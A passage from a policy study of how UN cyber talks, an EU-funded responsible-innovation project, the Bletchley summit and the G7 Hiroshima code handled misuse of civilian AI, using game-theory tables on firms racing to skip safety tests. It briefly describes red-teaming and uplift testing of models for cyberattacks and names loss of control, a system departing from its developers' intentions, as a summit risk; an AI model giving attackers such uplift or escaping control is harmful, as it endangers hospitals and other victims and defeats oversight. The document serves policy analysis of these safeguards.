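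Both groups finished in 2021 and reached consensus. The Working Group adopted the United Nations' *Final Substantive Report* (2021) on 12 March, and the experts completed the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) on 28 May. Neither report contains the words "artificial intelligence".

The experts came closest to addressing AI in a paragraph on "new and emerging technologies", which said that these give attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit. Their example was the internet of things, everyday devices connected to a network. Elsewhere they suggested that states consider technical and legal measures to guide how people develop and use new technology, but the aims they gave were inclusion and avoiding harm to communities.

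They did describe several dangers that AI can make worse. They noted a "worrying increase" in states' covert information campaigns against other states and expressed particular concern about attacks on health services. The Working Group added that some criminals and terrorists had shown abilities that only states used to have. States were discussing many of the harms that specialists expected from AI without discussing AI's part in them.

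AI does appear in a companion to the Working Group's consensus report, a summary by the chair that the United Nations published as an annex. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) explains that the Working Group could agree only by splitting a draft it had developed over several months into the consensus report and the chair's summary. The summary preserved ideas that lacked universal support. In it, the chair wrote that delegations had highlighted progress in machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, and had raised the pursuit of "increasing automation and autonomy" in cyber operations as a specific concern.

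The chair issued the summary on his own responsibility and warned that it did not reflect a consensus. But someone had raised AI before 2021, so it counts as a mention by the standard used for the other forums. It is unclear whether any state objected to including machine learning in the agreed text. It was listed with quantum computing, cloud services and big data, and the chair could have cut the whole list to shorten the report without much opposition.

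### The argument for technology-neutral rules

States also had a principled reason for leaving AI out. According to the chair's summary, they emphasised that measures on state conduct "should remain technology-neutral", because the concern was the misuse of technologies, not the technologies themselves. The consensus report keeps the point about misuse but not the word "neutral". Digital Watch's *1st Meeting of the third substantive session of the Open-Ended Working Group* shows that South Africa had proposed adding "technology neutral" to the introduction.

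According to this argument, a norm describes what a state should or should not do, whatever tool it uses. Under norm (f), a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly support anyone who does. An intelligence service that shut down a foreign power grid would violate this norm whether its programmers or an AI model wrote the code. States agreed on the norm in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and did not need to amend it to cover AI.

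Naming AI in the norms could have weakened them. States would have had to agree by consensus on a new text for each new tool, and a government caught using an unlisted tool might have claimed that the rules did not cover it. The chemical and biological weapons treaties avoid this problem by not limiting their bans to listed agents.

For attacks by states, this is a good argument against the claim of a gap. An existing forum had already set norms against such attacks, although the norms are voluntary.

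A principle about misuse has little to offer on other risks, such as accidents or the arms race that might follow if a few countries pulled far ahead in AI, because these can arise without anyone meaning harm. Developers also make their most important decisions, such as whom to supply, before any misuse takes place, so a diplomat concerned only with misuse can reasonably regard those decisions as somebody else's responsibility.

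### A criminal attack that no state ordered

Suppose a gang in one country uses a chatbot from a company in a second country to break into a hospital in a third. The gang locks the patients' files and demands a ransom. No government ordered the attack or knew of it. The eleven norms apply unevenly:

- Norm (f), on damaging critical infrastructure, does not apply, because no state carried out the attack or knowingly supported it.
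- Under norm (c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts". Lawyers normally keep this term for breaches by states, so a private crime may not count. The experts muddied the point by adding that a state should not permit a "non-State actor" to commit such acts either. In any case the gang's government must first know of the attack. Then it should take reasonable steps within its capacity, but nobody expects it to monitor everything that happens on its networks.
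- Norm (d) fits best. States should consider how best to exchange information, help each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist use of digital technology.
- Under norm (h), the gang's government should respond to an appropriate request to stop an attack on another state's critical infrastructure. Each state decides what it counts as critical, and the experts gave medical facilities as an example.
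- Under norm (i), states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools. This covers the gang's ransomware. It is doubtful that it covers a general-purpose chatbot, which millions of people use for ordinary work.

Most of this falls on the gang's government, and most of it comes after the attack has begun. The victim's government has to notice the attack, trace it, notify the right office abroad and wait for an answer. If AI lets more gangs attack more hospitals at once, these requests will pile up, and technology-neutral wording does not speed them up. The experts listed the speed of attacks and the difficulty of tracing them among the factors that increase risk.

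They also cautioned that evidence that an attack was launched from a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. This is sensible, because a gang could otherwise start a quarrel between two states by choosing where to rent a server. But if the gang's government has no capable police, there may be no state responsible for the attack and nobody who can make an arrest.

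The norms place the least responsibility on the country where the chatbot's developer is based. In their guidance on norm (i), the experts suggested that states could require sellers of digital products to build in safety and security throughout a product's life. A government could cite this to justify making an AI company test its models for usefulness to hackers. The experts did not propose such tests, and they seem to have had in mind products that hackers break into, much as the OECD did when it explained its own principle on misuse.

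Existing laws still apply to the gang, if the police can catch its members. Extortion is a crime almost everywhere, and the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention covers the break-in. The experts pointed to separate UN work on criminal use of digital technology, which led to the UN Convention against Cybercrime that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. But before 2023, the cyber talks did not discuss how to make the criminals' new tool less useful to them.

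### What crime and terrorism researchers published

Other parts of the UN were studying this question. In November 2020 UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with Europol, the EU's police agency, and the security company Trend Micro. The three organisations considered deepfakes the best-known criminal use of AI at the time. They also described tools for guessing passwords and defeating the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and they expected AI to help criminals choose ransomware victims and avoid detection. They recommended more research on defences, secure design of AI systems and closer cooperation between police and industry.

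In 2021 UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre followed with *Algorithms and Terrorism*. They considered how terrorists might use AI in cyberattacks, propaganda and fundraising, and in physical attacks with drones or self-driving cars. They found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were using AI directly, and offered the study as an early warning.

These reports dealt with the misuse of civilian AI more directly than anything governments had negotiated, so the UN as a whole did not ignore the subject before 2023. But researchers and officials wrote the reports, and governments did not have to agree to the text. The reports created no norms or commitments, and they set up no follow-up meetings where states might have to explain what they had done.

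The first report came out under the UN's name four months before the Working Group adopted its text and six months before the experts completed theirs, yet neither group mentioned AI in its agreed conclusions. One likely reason is how the UN divides its work. The experts noted that dedicated UN forums already dealt with criminal and terrorist use, and the Working Group concluded that future talks "should not duplicate existing UN mandates". A cyber diplomat who had read the 2020 report could have seen it as a matter for the crime forums, but the crime specialists had no mandate to negotiate on international security.

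### How the cyber talks treated AI by 2025

A second Open-ended Working Group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, met from 2021 to 2025. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the faster adoption of AI after ChatGPT among the developments that shaped the group's debate on threats, along with major incidents such as the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier.

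States explicitly discussed AI in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group*, which they adopted on 11 July 2025. They noted that large language models and generative models "have also reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They called for protecting AI systems and their training data, and accepted that cybercrime could grow enough to disrupt governments and affect international peace and security.

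This was a change, because large language models are mostly civilian products and states in a UN security forum open to every member had now agreed that these models help attackers. Brundage and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2018, seven years before states wrote it into the conclusions of these talks.

States then did little about the risks of AI. The paragraph on AI begins with the old point that technologies are "neutral in and of themselves". The only recommendation in the chapter on threats is to keep discussing threats and possible joint measures. A later passage encourages manufacturers to put product security ahead of speed to market. This would be useful advice for an AI company, but it covers digital products in general. States had moved from mentioning AI to discussing it, mostly after ChatGPT's release, which fits SIPRI's account of when governments changed course.

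### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Working Group's successor, usually called the Global Mechanism for short, is permanent. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate from Kiribati welcomed the end of moving "from one limited-time process to the next".

The Global Mechanism started slowly. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the opening session, which UNODA scheduled for 30 and 31 March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead the working groups. Members adopted the agenda only in July, at the first full meeting in New York. Some, such as Nicaragua and Venezuela, still argued that states should choose the groups' leaders by consensus instead of leaving the choice to the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador.

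AI was prominent in that July meeting. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* quotes a speaker who listed AI's impact among the issues that members had to tackle. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the institute drafted with AI tools and then checked, reports that delegations described AI as a "force multiplier" that finds vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks, produces convincing phishing messages in bulk and helps attackers with few resources. France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that spoke about AI.

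Members were also asked not to duplicate other UN talks, this time with the impact and governance of AI as the example. The request is reasonable because small delegations cannot attend everything, but it also recreates the danger of 2021. If cyber diplomats leave AI models to the AI talks, and the diplomats there leave attacks to them, neither group will discuss what a developer should do to keep a model from helping a ransomware gang.

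Two older disputes could also slow the Mechanism. The first is over legally binding agreements on information security, which Russia wants, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian association, shows. Russia opposes such agreements on autonomous weapons. The second dispute is over who may attend. A single state can object to a company, university or campaign group, and overturning the objection takes consensus. States have already objected to several organisations. This is a handicap for work on AI, because developers often see misuse of their models before any government does.

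Two thematic groups will do the more detailed work, and UNODA has scheduled them to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats and on technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. Its topic is broad enough to include an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. The groups can draft recommendations, but the full membership decides on them.

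## Why developers and states could not solve the problem separately

None of the forums described so far required a company to check, before releasing its AI, how an attacker might use it. UN officials first proposed that developers do this themselves, through responsible innovation. In *An Agenda for Disarmament*, announced on 24 May 2018, Secretary-General António Guterres promised to work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation. The promise, in a chapter on new means of warfare, follows a tribute to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

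Article 36, the group that had criticised the Geneva principles on autonomous weapons, warned in *Envisioning Sustainable Security* (2020) that promoting responsible innovation "is no substitute for political action, laws and policies". It also wanted people to debate whether a new weapon technology should exist at all. A developer's risk assessment rarely settles that question, because it usually starts after someone has decided to build the technology.

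### A grant for teaching developers

On 18 November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, EU member governments agreed in the Council of the European Union to fund a project by the UN disarmament office and SIPRI. The *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) provided €1,782,285.71 over 36 months to help the civilian AI community reduce the risk that "irresponsible actors" would misuse its work.

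Before the events of 2023, a group of governments funded a project on the misuse of civilian AI as a matter of international peace and security. This counts against SIPRI's account of when states began to act. It was a small step, though, as the same governments specified that the project was not meant to establish "any new standards, principles or regulation".

The EU's diplomatic service had drafted the proposal a month earlier. In *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), it wrote that existing arms control and diplomacy "may be insufficient" to deal with such misuse. It called responsible innovation a "self-governance mechanism". Its explanation for the problem was that people in civilian AI were often unaware of the risks, or reluctant to join discussions about arms control. Teaching is a sensible response to ignorance, and most of the project consisted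 of teaching:

- The organisers would write a handbook and produce about ten podcasts and a similar number of blog posts.
- They would hold four regional workshops for students and educators, each pairing an EU university with one from another region, and then an international one.
- They would bring companies, academics and officials together in roundtables and dialogues.

Two of the workshops, in Tallinn in February 2024 and Lisbon that June, had 18 participants each, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). The students took turns playing attackers and defenders. The handbook appeared in July 2025 so that professors elsewhere could run similar exercises. The organisers planned to survey participants before and after. Such surveys can measure what students learned, but not whether they later held back a dangerous product.

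### What developers were doing by 2025

Boulanin and colleagues, who consulted more than 200 experts, found the most progress at the largest companies. They list twelve, including Amazon and xAI, that had published safety frameworks describing the dangers of their models and how the companies respond to them. All twelve treated misuse as a priority.

These companies test models in two main ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, for instance on dangerous biology, that measures how much a model knows. In red-teaming, experts or other AI systems try to make the model do something harmful. Companies then filter the model's answers, limit how many requests a user can make and watch for suspicious activity. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed a way to detect when somebody has armed one of the robots.

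Methods for testing AI models are immature. OpenAI had its early language models tested for malicious software and misleading political content, but then found people using them to advertise a dubious medical product and act out racist fantasies. Companies also publish few technical details of their tests, arguing that the details would help attackers. That may be true, but withholding them prevents outsiders and competitors from judging how careful a company is.

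Small firms told Boulanin and colleagues that misuse was rarely among their main concerns and that they lacked the staff for thorough assessments. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers.

At universities, much of the research is theoretical, and doctoral students said it took a good deal of imagination to see how anyone could misuse it. Applied research is riskier. If a robotics group publishes an algorithm for controlling drone swarms, any army or armed group can download it. Large universities often have a board that can advise on such cases, but some researchers, especially junior ones, reportedly publish without consulting it.

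A workshop could help a student who had never thought about who else might want the swarm algorithm. It would help less with a student who understood the danger but expected a rival group to publish first, since universities promote people for publications and rarely for caution. Companies face a similar choice. Safety filters sometimes block harmless requests and can slow a chatbot down, so a careful company may offer most of its customers a slightly worse product.

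Boulanin and colleagues concluded that self-governance would not be enough. They still regard responsible innovation as the right practice, but want governments to ensure that everyone adopts minimum standards. Their diagnosis differs from that of the 2022 proposal, which was mainly about awareness.

### Two firms deciding whether to test

Suppose two firms are about to release similar AI models. Each can test its model carefully or rush it out. The numbers below are invented profits for each firm.

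| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If firm B tests, firm A gets 6 by testing and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by testing and 3 by rushing. A gets more by rushing in both cases, and B can reason the same way. Both firms therefore rush and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had tested. This can happen even if neither firm is ignorant or malicious, so a handbook would not prevent it.

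Now suppose a government imposes a fine of 3 on any firm that rushes. A firm that rushes alone gets 5 instead of 8, and if both rush, each gets 0. Each firm now does better by testing, whatever the other does. It gets 6 rather than 5 if the other tests, and 2 rather than 0 if the other rushes. So both test, each gets 6, and neither pays the fine. Both are better off than without the fine, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

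The result changes if the firms are in different countries and only A's government imposes the fine. A still tests. B pays no fine and knows that A will test, so it rushes and gets 8, leaving A with 2. Without any fine, each would have had 3, so A's government has left its own firm 1 worse off and the foreign competitor 5 better off. One firm now tests where neither did before, but criminals in A's country can still use B's untested model over the internet.

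Governments then face the same problem as the firms. If each cares only about its own firm's profit, the table for governments has the same numbers, with "imposes a fine" in place of "tests". Each government does better by leaving its firm alone, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both imposed the fine than if neither did. A government with a large market can partly avoid this problem by fining foreign firms that sell there, as the EU now can under its AI Act.

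Governments worry about acting alone. In January 2025 the new US administration revoked an order that had encouraged companies to work with the government to prevent misuse, saying it wanted to remove barriers to American AI innovation. Boulanin and colleagues link declining American interest in international coordination to talk of staying ahead of China.

### When trust is enough

If customers abandoned a rushed product once a tested one was available, a firm that rushed alone might get only 5, instead of the 8 in the original table, which has no fine. If both firms rushed, each would still get 3, because customers would have no tested product to switch to.

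A should now do whatever it expects B to do. If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 2 by testing. Both testing and both rushing are therefore stable outcomes, because neither firm gains by switching on its own. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares separately.

With these numbers, A should test if it thinks B is more likely than not to test, since at even odds either choice brings an average of 4. Trust matters here, and firms might reach the better outcome simply by showing each other their test results. Trust would not help in the original version, because even a firm certain that its competitor would test could still get 8 by rushing.

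A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and group interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. Shared information may be enough to solve a coordination problem, but a race requires penalties or rewards that change what each side gains.

### The conditions that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI, and Brundage had co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. They took responsible development to mean testing a system, assessing its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it.

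In their model, a firm should cooperate, which here means test, when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the probability that the other firm will test. The firm gets *a* if both test, *b* if it tests alone, *c* if it rushes alone and *d* if both rush. Each of their five conditions makes the left side larger or the right side smaller.

| Condition | What changes | In the original example | What could help |
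|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | The chance that the other firm tests | Openness about tests and plans |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | The 6 | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | The 2 | Safety research that makes testing cheaper |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | The 8 | Fines and liability |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | The 3 | Penalties that apply even when everyone rushes |

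The conditions affect one another. In the trust version of the example, raising the reward for joint testing from 6 to 8 lowers the trust a firm needs to test from one half to one quarter. A firm that knows its competitor needs less trust will also expect it to test more often. Distrust can spread in the same way, because each firm's suspicion gives the other a reason to rush.

Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about risks and about competitors' interests, doing research together, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. Their examples from other industries suggest that companies carry out such strategies best with government support. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body, which experts generally consider more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One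 possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a public regulator that can impose sanctions.

Their argument depends on the first company to market having an advantage. They acknowledge that later entrants can often learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, which may outweigh any head start. If so, the lone rusher's payoff of 8 shrinks and the problem may disappear. They present their work as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios", not a forecast.

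The model is also simpler than real competition. Companies compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because they can reward a competitor's restraint or retaliate against its haste. But they can also rush without realising it, or disagree about whether somebody has broken a promise. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* criticises the wider literature for making little use of what social scientists know about collective action.

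Askell and colleagues wrote about companies and left open how a race would differ if governments led it. They warned that national rules might fail because AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which could lead countries to compete by offering weaker rules. This supports the claim that states need to coordinate, but it does not show that governments understood the problem or acted because they did.

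### ChatGPT and the pause letter

In July 2019 OpenAI warned in a summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Boulanin and colleagues, who misdate the release to late 2023, write that it reportedly led Google, Anthropic and others to release their own products sooner. They add that many people who worked on safety at OpenAI later left because they disagreed with how carefully the company assessed risks. This is what one would expect from the two-firm example. But the evidence is second-hand, drawn from newspaper reports, a book and an internet forum post. It is also better evidence that companies sped up than that they took less care. A company can release a product sooner by dropping tests or by moving staff from other projects, and there are no figures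 here for how much testing anyone dropped.

Competition did not stop companies from working on safety, although it may have led them to do less than they would have done together. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice, and over the next two years most leading companies published safety frameworks. Firms in the original version of the example would have had no reason to do this. The companies' actual situation may have been closer to the trust version, or they may have expected regulation and wanted to influence it.

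On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly.

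These conditions fit the two-firm example, since a lab that paused alone would have lost ground to the others. No leading lab paused. This could be due to a collective action problem or, more simply, the companies may have thought the letter was wrong.

Charles Ovink of the UN disarmament office, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, criticised the letter for concentrating on hypothetical dangers from machines with human-like general intelligence. As in his 2022 article with Boulanin, he argued that the misuse of existing civilian AI was getting too little attention. Hanna and Bender similarly urged people in Scientific American that August to focus on the harm AI was already doing.

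Ovink had a point about the remedy as well as the emphasis, since a six-month pause in training would not have stopped criminals from using models that were already available. But concern about misuse is compatible with concern about more speculative dangers. A company that rushes is likely to skip tests for one as readily as tests for the other, and a rule that applied to all companies could require both.

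### Whether the market already rewards care

As Askell and colleagues acknowledge, economists generally accept that markets give companies a reason to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, scandals damage reputations, and victims can sue. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't abandon safety to do so, probably because regulation, liability and customers have made carelessness expensive. If the same were true of AI, a developer that rushed alone would never get its payoff of 8.

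These pressures are likely to be weaker for AI. Most customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not know. When many models together reduce trust in online information, a court cannot easily assign the loss to one company. Damages also cannot exceed what a company can pay, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

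The most serious weakness for international security is that the victims are often not the company's customers. A gang may use a chatbot to help lock the files of a hospital that never bought the product. The chatbot's paying customers lose nothing and may never hear of the attack. The attack damages the company's reputation only if somebody traces it to a particular model, which is difficult when the attacker is in another country and could have used any of several products.

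The objection is therefore strongest for accidents that harm paying customers and weakest for misuse against other people. Safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable for how others use its product. Microsoft seems to have agreed. In 2018 it called for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks.

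### Who gains from common rules

Regulation could also protect large companies from competition. The findings of Boulanin and colleagues give this objection some support. A large American company can hire biologists to test its models, while a small European one may have nobody working on misuse. If the law required the same assessment of both, the small firm would spend a far larger share of its income on it and might give up.

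Governments can reduce this effect by reserving the heaviest duties for the most capable models, which few small firms build. They can also pay for public testing facilities and provide the checklists that small firms asked for. Large firms would still keep some advantage, because any company that grew large enough would face the full cost.

In 2025, however, large companies did not act as if they expected to profit from strict rules. In private meetings with Boulanin and colleagues that spring, their representatives preferred voluntary commitments and light national regulation, and doubted that a UN body could respond quickly enough. Academics and campaigners suspected that the companies also wanted to avoid the cost of complying with international rules.

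People working on AI in countries that build little of it were more supportive of international rules. Many saw such rules as the only way to correct harms that fall mainly on poorer countries.

If a large company did ask for common rules, its motives would be hard to judge, because a company stuck in a race and a company hoping to burden its competitors would both want rules that apply to everyone. But even a self-interested proposal might reduce the risk.

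### How to tell what moved states

A collective action problem normally gives governments a reason to do nothing and hope that others go first, so it cannot explain on its own why they began to act. Boulanin and colleagues' explanation depends on states having recognised the problem and decided to solve it together. Two other explanations, which would each leave different evidence, are at least as plausible. Governments may have responded to publicity about AI, or they may have wanted an advantage over a rival.

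| | Collective action problem | Publicity | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons governments give** | Competition leads firms to test too little, and national rules cannot fix this | The public is worried and expects a response | Another state must not get ahead |
| **Who takes part** | The main competitors, including the United States and China | Any government that wants to be seen acting | Allies, without the rival |
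| **What they agree** | Similar duties for all, with ways to check compliance | Declarations and new meetings | Export controls, subsidies and rules that mostly burden foreign firms |
| **How long it lasts** | As long as firms keep racing | Until attention moves elsewhere | Until the balance between the rivals changes |

Checks on compliance are the most useful sign that states understood the problem. Inspections or penalties make it less profitable to rush, while a declaration is easy to make and leaves the numbers in the table unchanged. We should also expect such states to make their own duties depend on others accepting similar ones. If a government imposed costly rules on its leading companies without waiting for other states, that would count against this explanation, unless its market was large enough for the rules to reach foreign firms too.

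ChatGPT intensified competition between companies and put AI on front pages in the same weeks, so the timing of government action in 2023 is poor evidence of which prompted it. Governments' actions after the initial attention faded are better evidence.

Rivalry is harder to separate from the collective action problem, because rivals can share an interest in restraint. The United States and China might each want to lead in AI and still prefer that neither rushes. An agreement between them would therefore support the collective action explanation, while measures against each other would support the rivalry explanation. There is already some evidence of rivalry in Europe, where several governments became less worried about civilian products being turned into weapons after Ukraine's forces came to rely on modified commercial technology, according to Boulanin and colleagues.

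The EU's November 2022 grant fits none of the three explanations well. It came before ChatGPT, it was not aimed at a rival, and its stated reasons concerned awareness more than competition. SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* traces the project to Guterres's 2018 agenda, so more likely, officials and researchers who had promoted the idea for several years found a government body willing to fund it.

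## The Bletchley summit and the G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed a declaration on the dangers of such systems. Boulanin and colleagues count the code, the summit and the EU's AI Act as the three most significant steps states had taken, so they are a good test of whether governments acted because they recognised a collective action problem.

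### How Britain chose the subject and the guests

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide to the event, limited it to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. The guide focused on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which a system departs from its developers' intentions.

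Officials thought that existing forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe could best deal with misinformation, discrimination and the automation of jobs. Political misuse, the risk that most alarmed the experts SIPRI consulted, was therefore not central to the agenda, though one session discussed elections.

Military AI was left out too. Boulanin reports that observers saw the narrow agenda as an effort not to repeat or compete with other talks, including those on autonomous weapons. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), military use "was not the main subject of discussion on either day", and Britain and others welcomed the separate summit on it in The Hague. Yet the misuse of civilian models was at the top of the agenda. A meeting could evidently exclude military use and still address misuse by criminals and terrorists,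 which had rarely been tried in earlier civilian texts. This was easy for Britain because it was starting a new meeting and had no mandate to renegotiate.

The organisers planned for about 100 participants and about 150 came, far fewer than at the summit in The Hague. One argument for a short guest list was that few countries and companies can build frontier models. Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted him to exclude China, but argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Russia was not represented.

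Critics objected to the summit's scope weeks before the event, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that most of the risks applied equally to the specialised AI that companies were already selling. The cases in earlier sections partly support this criticism. The summit's scope covered a gang's use of a chatbot for extortion and might have covered drug-discovery software, but it did not cover a camera drone that follows vehicles and probably did not cover a simple voice-cloning program.

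### What 28 countries signed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" of frontier models, or from unintended problems of control. Its signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and added that the models might amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

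The signatories also agreed that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries can best address them together. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit harmful abilities, in particular to prevent misuse. Because this recommendation was aimed at misuse, it counts as acting on the risk by the standard applied to earlier forums. But it was mild, and each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Nobody undertook to check on anybody else.

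The declaration does not mention weapons or armed forces, and refers to peace only as something AI might enhance. Participants were blunter in the discussions. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), those at a session chaired by Canada's industry minister concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyber attacks or design biological and chemical weapons. They expected the danger to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. Brundage and colleagues had warned of such misuse five years earlier, and ministers were now discussing it as a subject in its own right.

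### The agreement on testing

The next day, a smaller group went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supported testing new models for risks to national security, safety and society before and after release. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part. The governments planned to build their own expertise, work towards shared methods, and pass results to countries where a model would be used, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

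British accounts of the agreement were stronger than its text. Officials wrote in the chair's summary that participants had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models", and Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the statement itself, governments only "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that models developed in their countries get external evaluations, in line with their own laws. The participants also did not specify what should happen when a model does badly. A company could learn from testing that its model helps people design pathogens and release it anyway without breaking the agreement.

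Some participants suggested going further by giving voluntary commitments legal force, treating models as dangerous until proven safe, and letting governments test models early in training. The chair's summary lists these as ideas for later summits.

The Bletchley summit's most durable result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. Britain launched one to test models and study their risks, and the United States announced its own. Sunak said that until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them.

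### The security provisions of the G7 code

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and named the group's work on AI after Hiroshima. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to companies, universities and public bodies. It has 11 actions, seven of which bear most directly on security:

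- **Action 1:** identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
- **Action 2:** after release, find and deal with weaknesses and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
- **Action 3:** publish what a system can do, where its limits lie and which uses are inappropriate.
- **Action 4:** work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
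- **Action 6:** protect systems against intruders, hackers and disloyal employees.
- **Action 7:** where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
- **Action 8:** give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.

The other four concern internal risk policies, the use of AI to address problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

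Boulanin and colleagues praise the G7 for going beyond the aspirational principles of texts such as UNESCO's and for covering specific kinds of misuse, such as chemical and biological weapons. But they find the code still very general, with little guidance on which risks to put first, how to test for them or what expertise a company needs.

### How a developer would apply it

Suppose a company has built a model that writes software and is good at finding security flaws. Under action 1, it would first consider who might abuse the model, such as a ransomware gang. It could then ask people with no hacking experience to break into a practice network, half of them using the model and half using only a search engine. If the first group needed two days and the second needed ten, the company could train the model to refuse certain requests, or offer its strongest features only to customers whose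 identity it has checked.

Action 2 would apply after release. If the company noticed several accounts asking about the same hospital's software, it would investigate and perhaps close the accounts. Under action 4, it would also warn other developers, because the gang would probably try a competitor's chatbot next.

The code sets no limit on how much help a model may give an attacker, so the company has to decide for itself whether its test result is acceptable. It might decide that its safeguards are good enough and release the model that week, while a competitor with the same result holds its own model back for six months. Both have followed action 1, but the competitor has lost half a year of sales. The code therefore doesn't change the profit from rushing in the previous section's two-firm example. It could still help firms that would be careful if they trusted each other, since it gives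 them a common list of what careful firms do.

### Reporting without inspection

The code included no way to check who followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 based on the code's 11 actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that organisations describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and that anyone can read their answers online.

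The OECD first published reports from 19 organisations, announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and eventually analysed 25 from the first round. It launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and invites organisations to update their answers every year (OECD, 2026).

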